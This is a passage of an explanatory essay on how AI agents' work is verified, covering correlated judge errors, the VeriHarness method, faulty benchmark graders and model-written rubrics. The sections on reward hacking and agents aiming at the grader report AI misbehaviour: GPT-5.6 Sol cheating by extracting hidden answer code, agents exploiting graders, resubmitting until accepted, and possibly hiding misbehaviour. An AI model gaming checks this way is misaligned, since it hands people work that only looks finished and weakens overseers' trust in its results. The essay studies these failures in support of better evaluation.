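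Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, and more agreement between models from the same company. If the trend continues, a better verifier will find more errors overall but be less likely to catch those of a similarly capable agent. Both results are correlations, though, and Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

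### Do the newest models err together?

Later evidence shows that stronger models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

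Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three judges, the result is about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, only about one percentage point better than their average accuracy. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different developers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40).

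Frontier models shared few errors with small open-weight models (the correlation was only 0.07), but the small models were much less accurate. A majority vote of six frontier and five small judges was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three frontier judges alone.

Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the ground truth. If the label is wrong and three judges all give the right answer, the calculation counts three errors on the same item. This matters more for strong judges because a larger share of their apparent errors may be label mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found errors shared by very different kinds of judges and suggested disagreement among the human raters as one possible cause.

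Models seem to err more independently when they apply rubrics to agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. If overlap means the percentage of two models' combined errors that both made, the figure for Hossain and colleagues' judges would be about 42%. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required, which another model may not do. A second model may therefore help more with checking long jobs than the results on short answers suggest.

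### When agreement is weak evidence

People often treat the most common answer from several attempts as the best one, which works if wrong answers scatter. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows mathematically that a wrong answer can win a high share of the votes only if the errors concentrate on it. If a model's errors always spread evenly over at least three wrong answers, no wrong answer can get more than a third of the votes in the long run. In the revenue job, every attempt that uses the draft report makes the same error and arrives at 100 million, so even a unanimous vote wouldn't show that the answer is correct.

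Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of them was right. The majority vote probably fell short partly because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes.

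Having the same model repeat its judgment can add even less. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) had models judge the same items several times with some randomness in their output. The median correlation between a model's errors across repetitions was 1.00, and a vote among three repetitions barely improved the results.

An agent's attempts at a long job vary more because it can open different files and make different choices along the way. Zhang and colleagues, who built VeriHarness, collected ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each APEX-Agents task. They treated each rubric criterion as one claim and compared what the attempts said about it. For any claim, the share of attempts that give the value v is π(v), and the entropy is

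H(π) = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

where the sum runs over the different values. Entropy is 0 if all the attempts give the same value, and rises as they spread over more values. In the revenue example, the memos all agree on the currency, so its entropy is 0. They split two to one on the amount, so its entropy is −(2/3 × ln 2/3 + 1/3 × ln 1/3), or about 0.64. Leaving something out counts as a value too, so ten attempts that all omit a required figure are unanimous.

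All attempts agreed on 917 of the 1,692 claims, and the agreed value was right 66% of the time. For the 775 disputed claims, the most frequent value was right 47% of the time, though at least one attempt had the right value 74% of the time. Agreement was therefore some evidence of correctness, but far too little to justify skipping the check. A model marked the claims using the experts' rubrics, so errors in the rubrics or the marking also affect these figures.

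### How VeriHarness checks ten attempts

VeriHarness uses the same model for the agent and the verifier. The verifier can read the task, the source files, and each attempt's artifact, final files and trajectory, but not the benchmark's rubric or reference answers. It can also search the files and run programs. People wrote a library of instructions, called skills, that describe common errors and how to check for them.

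Two investigators work at the same time in separate conversations, and neither sees the other's findings. One, the disagreement resolver, looks for claims on which the attempts differ. It tries to choose the check that will reduce its uncertainty the most:

Gain(check) = E[H(b) − H(b after the check)]

In this formula, b is the probability that the resolver currently gives each possible value, and E is the average over the check's possible results. These probabilities can differ from the share of attempts that produced each value. If the resolver considered 100 million and 120 million equally likely, the entropy would be ln 2, or about 0.69. A check that was certain to settle the question would reduce it to 0. The model uses the same idea to decide what to look at, but doesn't calculate these numbers.

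In the revenue job, the resolver checks the folder's version history and finds that the final report replaced the draft, so it rules out 100 million, even though two of the three memos gave that figure. If the evidence had ruled out both figures, the resolver could not have recorded a new one unless the evidence established it.

The other investigator, the consensus challenger, examines claims that all the attempts agree on. It has no conflicting answers to compare, so it has to come up with ways the shared answer could be wrong. It may recalculate a number from the raw data, check whether the attempts used a term as the source defines it, or search the task for requirements that every attempt missed. For the memos, it checks the source file's metadata and finds that the currency should be euros.

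In a third conversation, the same model reviews both sets of findings. It receives the evidence but not the investigators' reasoning, and can uphold a finding, overturn it or leave it unresolved. It then chooses the attempt with the fewest important defects and lists the changes needed. Here it chooses the memo with 120 million and changes the currency from dollars to euros. It delivers the corrected memo with a record of the checks, evidence and any unresolved claims. If the evidence doesn't settle which reading of the task is right, it presents both readings where the format allows.

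A verifier that could only choose among the three memos would still have delivered the wrong currency, even after finding both mistakes.

### How much of the possible gain it achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriHarness on five benchmarks with ten attempts per task. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8, on each benchmark's own scale from 0 to 100. "Perfect selection" means always choosing the attempt with the highest official score.

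| Benchmark | Single attempt | Selection | Selection and revision | Perfect selection | Share of gap closed by selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-Agents | 35.8 | 41.2 | 47.5 | 53.8 | 30% |
| Workspace-Bench Lite | 60.5 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 72.4 | 38% |
| WorkBuddy Bench | 79.0 | 83.0 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 38% |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | 30.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 39.6 | 35% |
| JobBench | 42.8 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 19% |
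| Average | 49.6 | 53.7 | 56.1 | 63.1 | 30% |

On average, selection gained 4.1 of a possible 13.5 points, or about 30%. The agent had already produced the work that would have earned the other 70%, but the verifier didn't choose it. Some of those points may be unreachable, because the highest official score sometimes goes to an attempt that the grader marked too generously. Revision isn't limited to 13.5 points, since it can produce a better artifact than any of the ten attempts.

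With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average rose from 47.2 to 51.6 with selection and to 53.4 with revision. Perfect selection would have given 62.7, so selection closed about 28% of the gap.

VeriHarness also did better than the other selection methods in the study. With Claude Opus 4.8, majority voting averaged 50.4, and LLM-as-a-Verifier, the scoring method of Kwok and colleagues, averaged 51.2. An agentic verifier with the same files and tools as VeriHarness, but without its skills or separate investigators, averaged 51.6, a gain about half as large as VeriHarness's.

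The skills seem to account for most of the difference. With revision, the simpler agentic verifier averaged 53.1, VeriHarness without skills 53.8 and the full system 56.1. Dividing the work between investigators therefore added little until they also had instructions on what to check. The model was the same throughout, and much of the improvement came from instructions that people had supplied.

The verifier never sees a task's rubric, but some of the human-written skills describe how the benchmarks grade each type of artifact, which complicates the claim that it works without the grading criteria. The people who wrote the skills also drew on failures in development tasks, and the main results may include some of those tasks because they cover the full benchmarks. A company with different kinds of work might gain less from the same skill library.

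Another weakness in the grading is that the official grader for Workspace-Bench Lite was built on Claude Opus 4.8. In the results above, the same model did the work, checked it and graded it, and an error it missed all three times would inflate the score. SpreadsheetBench 2 avoids this by comparing cells with a reference workbook. VeriHarness still improved the score there, by 3.3 points with selection and 4.2 with revision, so shared bias can't explain all the gains.

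Selection with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.92 per task, and applying the revisions cost about three times as much. The attempts cost more. Zhang and colleagues spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts with the two models, or at least $38 for every ten. The method therefore makes most sense when an error would have serious consequences, or when the user was going to run several attempts anyway.

### Errors that every attempt shares

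The gains from selection came almost entirely from tasks on which the attempts disagreed. On APEX-Agents, selection with Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.1 points above the average attempt on the 262 tasks where the attempts gave different answers, but only 0.6 points above it on the 154 tasks where all ten gave the same answer. This is partly because choosing among ten copies of the same answer can hardly change the result.

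A shared error can be fixed only through revision, after the challenger has found it. The challenger alone, with revision allowed, raised Claude Opus 4.8's average over the five benchmarks from 49.6 to 52.6. The resolver alone raised it to 54.3, and both together raised it to 56.1, so each found errors that the other did not.

The challenger rarely did harm. When Zhang and colleagues compared its findings on APEX-Agents with the rubric, they found no case where it rejected a claim that all ten attempts had right. Its main weakness was missing errors that the attempts shared. In about 70% of the shared errors it missed, it had checked a correct intermediate result, but the error was in a later step.

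For example, suppose ten attempts correctly report revenue of 120 million euros, up from 100 million the year before. They all calculate growth by dividing the 20 million increase by the new figure instead of the old one, which gives 16.7% instead of 20%. A challenger that only traces the two revenue figures to the final reports will confirm both and pass the wrong growth rate. To catch the error, it has to recalculate the growth rate, which is the number the analyst asked for.

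## Work that passes the check and does not do the job

Even a verifier that applies its criteria perfectly can pass bad work, because the test, the written criterion and what the person wanted can all differ. Suppose an analyst asks for a function that calculates revenue growth, and the written criterion is that it must be correct for any two years. A function that always returns 20% fails that criterion, but it can pass a test that only checks years when growth was 20%. A function that meets the criterion can still give the analyst the wrong number if she needed growth without a division that the company sold.

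### Code that passed its tests and broke the written condition

Sun and colleagues, who designed the certificate method, describe a Terminal-Bench task where the test did not match the written criterion. The agent had to find the dominant eigenvector and eigenvalue of a matrix faster than NumPy, a standard Python library for numerical work.

A matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers, called a vector, into another. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 3) turns (0, 1) into (0, 3), so (0, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. It is the dominant eigenvector because the other eigenvalue, 2, is smaller.

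The task allowed any real matrix up to 10 by 10, with numbers in the usual 64-bit format. Its instructions included the acceptance condition that the matrix times the vector must equal the eigenvalue times the vector, within a small tolerance.

The agent wrote a shortcut for 2-by-2 matrices. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), its code solved a quadratic equation to get the eigenvalue λ. If b was not zero, it then used (b, λ − a) as the eigenvector and scaled it to length 1. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but the 64-bit format keeps only about 16 significant digits.

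The verifier tested 4,083 matrices and found one that breaks the condition. In that matrix, a and b are both about −5.4 × 10²³, c is −0.53 and d is 0.93. The true eigenvalue λ differs from a by about 0.5, but 64-bit numbers of that size are about 67 million apart, so the computer stores λ and a as the same number. It therefore calculates the two sides of the condition, λ − a and the scaled vector, as exactly 0 and (−1, 0).

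| | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matrix × vector | 5.44 × 10²³ | 0.53 |
| Eigenvalue × vector | 5.44 × 10²³ | 0 |

The second numbers should match, but they differ by 0.53. By default, NumPy's comparison function allows a difference of only 10⁻⁸ from zero, so the condition fails. Another simple formula, (λ − d, c), avoids the subtraction that caused the problem. It gives a vector of about (−1, −9.66 × 10⁻²⁵), which meets the condition. NumPy's own routine also meets it on this matrix.

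The benchmark gave the agent's code full marks because its tests never included a matrix like this. Two tests checked correctness, but both started the random number generator from the same point, so they used the same nine matrices, one for each size from 2 to 10. A separate speed test generated 100 more matrices per size but did not check the code's answers. The code therefore passed a correctness check on only one 2-by-2 matrix, whose entries were random numbers, mostly between −3 and 3.

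### A bug or a reward hack?

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, which usually means getting a high score from a grader without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The best argument for the label is that the agent delivered the shortcut despite a warning sign in its own tests. It first tried 500 ordinary random matrices of each size and found no failures, but when it then tested matrices that mixed numbers of very different magnitudes, a 2-by-2 matrix failed the condition.

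But nothing in the paper's account shows that the agent was aiming at the tests. The task asked for speed, so a shortcut was a legitimate way to do the job, and this one works on ordinary matrices. The bug also gained the agent very little, because picking the safer formula would probably take only one extra comparison. To me, the most natural reading is that the agent saw signs of the bug and failed to fix it. The distinction affects the remedy, because more varied test inputs would catch a numerical bug, but an agent that deliberately targets the tests may target the new ones too.

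Whether a person would have cared depends on what the code was for. The agent's vector differs from the correct one by less than 10⁻²⁴, so someone who needs only the direction would never notice, but multiplying the vector by a number around 10²³ would give 0 instead of about 0.5. Judging by their tests, the task's writers probably had ordinary matrices in mind, but their condition covers every matrix of the allowed size. Taken literally, that condition may be impossible to meet, because numbers near the limit of the 64-bit format can make almost any routine overflow.

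The same verifier rejected a good video-processing program because it read a clause about permitted packages too literally. Sun and colleagues count that rejection as an error and the eigenvalue refutation as a success, but in both cases the verifier held the work to the exact wording of the task. Only someone who knows what the task's authors wanted can tell which rejection was correct.

*SpecBench* (2026) uses "reward hacking" in a similarly broad sense, for code that passes the tests but departs from the user's real goal. It contains 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then combine the same features, as a real user would. All the frontier agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller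 models.

SpecBench argues that an agent doing the job honestly could build something that also passes the hidden tests. That seems too strong, because an honest programmer can also write two features that work separately but fail when combined. The larger gaps for smaller models could simply mean that they are worse at programming. The results are good evidence that passing the visible tests is not enough, but they don't show what the agents were trying to do.

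### Faults in graders that people made

The eigenvalue tests were too lenient, but tests can also be so strict that they reject correct work. Many tests in SWE-bench Verified are too strict, even though experts had screened the benchmark. It contains 500 faults from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent sees a fault's description and the unrepaired code, and hidden tests check its repair. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removed those with bad tests or unclear descriptions.

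OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, which covered 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults in the tests or the description.

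In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the original repair that a correct solution did not need. For example, one problem was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a program expects. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the problem description. An agent that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail the tests.

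In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. One task came from a repair that fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three, so an agent could follow the description exactly and still fail.

The 59.4% comes from problems that a strong model often failed, and bad tests are a common reason for failing, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, which means that at least about 16% of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%. Auditing problems that models fail is also a poor way to find lenient tests, because models tend to pass those.

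A model that passes a flawed test may have seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`. The model wrote in its reasoning that later versions of the software had this parameter, which it had apparently learned from release notes in its training data. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions.

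OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents inspected the files and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

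The two reviews weren't fully independent, because the engineers could see the automatic analysis after forming their own view. Both covered only the tasks the filter flagged, and it may have missed other faulty ones. The reviews differed most on lenient tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers called the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Models may be worse than people at noticing that a test is missing.

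SWE-bench Pro's scores also suggest that models pass some broken tasks. The best reported pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 72.6%. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, it would score 65.9%. So a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% of the benchmark, or at least 14% using the engineers' count. It could have passed them because the tests were lenient, because it correctly guessed unstated requirements or because it knew the original repairs.

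Mathematics has clearer right answers than software, but its graders also contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, many of which would take a researcher hours or days, which probably makes errors in them harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch thought most of the flags were valid but planned a thorough human review before publishing new scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the version released in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

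These corrections are encouraging for the use of models as verifiers, since models helped people find errors that the original vetting missed. Because of those errors, earlier measurements of a verifier on these benchmarks may have counted correct verdicts as mistakes.

Checkers for agents that use a web browser or desktop have similar problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 23 of these verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases, the agent had done the task and the checker had rejected its work. In one, the agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts on a forum, but the benchmark marked the attempt as a failure. In the other 7 cases, the task itself was broken. One task required the battery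 percentage of a virtual machine that reported no battery.

The error rate varied with the type of check, though the samples are small. Checkers that compared an answer, web address or page with an expected result wrongly rejected 5 of 23 attempts on the benchmark WebArena. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts in 24 attempts on WorkArena, where programs check fields in business records, but the true error rate there could be as high as about 14%.

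Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled all 150 attempts. They disagreed on 74, either about the verdict or about why the agent failed. Two groups of people then independently labelled those 74 and 30 others. Only the models labelled the remaining 46, and although they agreed, both could have made the same mistakes. The study examined only recorded failures, so it can't show how often the checkers pass bad work.

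### What software maintainers would accept

Even a correct test covers only part of what people want from code. Maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project, also care whether a change is readable and documented, and whether it breaks anything else. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, compared automatic test results with these wider standards in two studies.

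METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent passed all the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 attempts by hand, including 4 that had passed, and judged that none of the 15 was ready to merge.

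None of the four passing attempts included adequate tests, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or data types. One did not implement the main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing attempt, about a third of the time it took to do the task from scratch. The agent had done useful work, but an analyst who relied on the tests it passed would think the job was finished.

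The sample is tiny, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR estimated the repair times by comparing each attempt with the human version, without anyone making the repairs. The agent was basic and had no project-specific tools or instructions, so some of its failures might disappear if someone reminded it to write documentation.

For a larger study in March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 of the original human repairs. Most of the models' changes had passed the benchmark's tests. Without knowing which changes came from people, the maintainers decided whether they would merge each one.

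The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, even though their projects had already merged all of them. Experts disagree about the quality of code, as they do about reports, and a reviewer may reject something that a colleague accepted. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate would score 50%. The models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted merge rates. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

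Maintainers rejected some of the changes for style, but rejected others because the code broke another part of the program or didn't fix the fault. METR also tried a softer standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% ready. The models still scored only about half as well as they did on the tests, so fussiness about finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

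The comparison was unfair to the agents because they got only one try, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after hearing the maintainer's objections. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs. But METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the standard easier for agents to meet. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that more recent models might do better.

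In METR's study, the maintainers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected acceptable work. OpenAI's audit found many more faulty tests, but it looked at problems that a strong model often failed. For the kind of changes in METR's sample, the tests seem to pass unacceptable work much more often than they reject acceptable work.

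### Agents that aim at the grader

The failures above can happen even when an agent tries its best to do the task. Some agents instead look for a way to pass the check without doing it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found so much cheating that it could not reliably measure the model's ability. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

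METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's definition is narrower than SpecBench's, and the eigenvalue code probably wouldn't count as cheating under it, because that agent broke a condition but neither exploited the environment nor used a forbidden method.

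METR tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three attempts that pass by cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
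| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | 4 of 10 (40%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 4 of 7 (57%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10 (70%) | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures. This measures how often the agent will deliver legitimate work, but it may underestimate what the model could do if it didn't cheat. Leaving those attempts out assumes that the model would have succeeded as often on the tasks where it cheated as on the others, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes measures how often the agent gets past the grader.

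The estimates are also unstable because few of METR's tasks are long enough. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more. A few changed verdicts can therefore shift the estimate a lot. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

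All this depends on detecting the cheating. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which an ordinary user may not have. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so easy to see, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. It added that a future model that misbehaved less visibly could be more worrying if it had learned to hide its misbehaviour. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

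Longer tasks give agents more time to look for weaknesses in a grader. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, audited 20 tasks and found at least one attempt to cheat on 15 of them. None of the attempts that delivered an exploit earned any credit, so a carefully built grader can withstand cheating, at least by the agents in that study. But agents still have a strong incentive to cheat, because the cheating attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task.

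When the grader is a model, an agent can also make its work more convincing to the grader without making it more correct, according to 2026 papers by Khalifa and colleagues and by Zhou, both of which Sun and colleagues cite.

### Trying until the verifier accepts

An agent can also get past a verifier without trying to deceive it. If a verifier sometimes passes bad work and the agent can keep submitting, bad work will probably get through eventually.

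The verifier in the memo example accepted 40% of bad memos. If the agent can't do the job, every memo it writes is bad. If it can submit up to five and the verifier's errors are independent, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. Even a verifier that accepted only 5% of bad memos would accept at least one of the five 23% of the time. The risk is greatest on jobs the agent can't do, because it will keep submitting bad work until the verifier accepts it or the tries run out.

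Feedback changes these odds. If the verifier explains what is wrong, the agent may fix the error, as happened in some of Sun and colleagues' runs. But it may also fix only what the verifier mentioned. For example, a memo that keeps the draft's figure but adds a more precise citation might pass on the second try.

Using a verifier to choose the best of many attempts has a similar effect. An attempt can score highly because the work is good or because the verifier has overrated it. The more attempts there are, the more likely it is that one contains an error that leads the verifier to overrate it. Training can strengthen the effect, because developers often reward a model for passing automatic checks across many tasks. In its 2025 study, METR suggested that such training could be one reason why agents do better on tests than on documentation and code quality. It also warned that using such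 scores to improve models could make reward hacking worse.

One defence is to keep a final check separate from the checks that give the agent feedback. In the example, suppose each memo that passes the first verifier goes to a second, which also accepts 40% of bad memos but makes independent errors. If the agent gets only one chance at this final check, the probability that it delivers a bad memo falls from 92% to about 37%. SpecBench's hidden tests work on the same principle. The benefit disappears if both checks share a flawed criterion. For example, if neither requires the currency to match the final report, a memo in dollars can pass both on the first try.

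## Whether models can supply the criteria

People write most acceptance criteria today, and the work is slow. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks. A model can write a rubric in minutes, so teams may want to let it decide what the analyst's memo has to contain as well as whether the memo contains it.

### The case for human criteria

Whether work succeeds depends partly on what the requester wants. Nothing in the analyst's folder shows that she needed revenue figures that excluded the division the company had sold. A model might flag the sale, but only she can say whether it matters.

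A model that writes the criteria may also repeat the worker's mistake. If both treat the draft as the FY2025 report, the criterion will require the memo to match the draft, and the incorrect memo will pass. Having a different model write the criteria reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because models from different developers often make the same errors.

A second model could check the criteria and a third could check the second, but the chain has to end somewhere. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes that the final check's errors must have a different cause from the errors it should catch. A physical measurement or the result of running a program meets this condition, but another language model's answer does not, because both models may go wrong for the same reason. This is too strict as a yes-or-no rule, since some pairs of models share far fewer errors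 than others, and people share errors too. Still, a chain of ten similar models gives much less assurance than ten independent checks.

People contribute both their wishes and their factual beliefs to criteria. The analyst has authority over what she wants, so if she says the figure must exclude the division, it must. But she can be wrong about facts. If she believed that growth from 100 million to 120 million was 16.7%, a calculator would be more reliable than she is. Human criteria are therefore hardest to replace when they specify what someone wants.

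### Where facts can replace a rubric

Some questions need no rubric. A proof checker can confirm every step of a proof, and a laboratory can test whether a new battery lasts ten hours. Later events can also show whether work was good, as when a forecast comes true.

Even then, someone has to choose what to test. A person decided that ten hours was enough. With a proof, someone has to confirm that the agent proved the right statement. Yin discusses a system that checks a model's reasoning in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Lean checks the proofs reliably, but a language model writes the statements they prove. A check can also confirm an answer without showing that it is complete. Putting x = 2 into x² = 4 shows that 2 is a solution, but not that −2 is another. Using later events to check a forecast has different problems, since the forecast can come true by luck and the analyst has to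 accept or reject the memo today.

A better objection to human criteria is that people often write bad ones. Faulty tests have rejected correct code and passed incomplete code, and expert rubrics have similar problems. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) reviewed several sets of expert rubrics before using them in an experiment. They dropped the chemistry tasks from one benchmark because some criteria were vague and others set inconsistent standards for numerical precision. HealthBench pairs health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and its human-written example answers did not score highly on those rubrics. The rubrics may require more than a good answer needs, or the answer writers and rubric writers may have had different priorities.

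### Rubrics written from the task alone

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares human-written and model-written rubrics. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each with a human label for the better one. For each request, two annotators each wrote a rubric without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two, keeping only criteria that had consensus. Most of the final rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

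A model then judged each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the request, and with the human rubric. These are the results for four of the seven judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

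All seven judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human rubric than with their own. More compute did not close the gap. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it sampled, but reached 75.4% with only two random criteria from the human rubric.

The models often accepted a false premise in the request. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL database queries to MongoDB's query language in "all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to say that this is unrealistic and to state which cases the code covers. The model's rubric treated "all the cases" as a condition to meet and required particular software libraries, which the user hadn't mentioned. It therefore favoured code falsely presented as complete over a partial solution that stated its limits. Another user asked what 120,000 would save over 30 years but gave no interest rate.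 The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded an answer that assumed 3% and did the calculation correctly.

These examples support the worry about shared mistakes, because a worker that overlooks the missing interest rate would pass a rubric that overlooks it too. The gap also extended beyond matters of taste. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the judge, human rubrics raised accuracy from 58.7% to 92.6% on code and from 61.3% to 79.7% on general chat. The largest increase was on safety, from 31.3% to 95.0%, because the human rubrics stated when a model should refuse.

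The figure of 22 to 28 points is probably too high for ordinary work. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues chose hard cases, including many where the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 picked the better answer less often than a coin toss would, which shows how misleading the pairs were. The requests also needed only one answer and came with no files to inspect, whereas an agentic verifier might learn from a company's files which details matter to that company.

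Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also compared model-written criteria with human ones. The best of five methods recovered 53.8% of the human criteria, and 68.7% of the criteria it wrote matched none of them. The paper counts unmatched criteria as hallucinations, which is too harsh, since some could be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out. The missing human criteria are stronger evidence of a problem, because adding them improved the verdicts so much.

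Correct criteria did not guarantee correct verdicts. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

Other studies also found problems with criteria written by models. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that generated rubrics captured the general intent of a request but missed the detailed clinical criteria in human ones. The model's rubrics came closer to the human ones when it was shown human rubrics for similar requests. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a model rewrote experts' criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, and agreement between the model judge and people fell by 15% to 20%. Short, relevant examples had improved agreement, so the rewriting probably lowered it by changing what the criteria meant or emphasised. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation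 to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites evidence that rubrics from one model are consistent with each other but differ from those of other models, which suggests that they partly reflect the model's habits and not just the task's needs.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

A model may write better criteria if it can see which answers people prefer. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, gave a model pairs of answers with human preferences and had it propose criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the other. They collected these criteria in a shared bank. For each new request, a small program selects up to six criteria from the bank based on the request alone. A model judge then compares two answers to the request on each criterion.

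The comparison produces a margin:

F = Σ α_i × w_i × z_i

Here α_i is the program's estimate of how relevant criterion i is to the request, and w_i is the criterion's overall importance, learned from the human preferences. The judge's comparison, z_i, starts at 1 if only the first answer passes, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both get the same mark. The judge then adds 0.25 if it rates the first answer better on that criterion, or subtracts 0.25 if it rates the second better.

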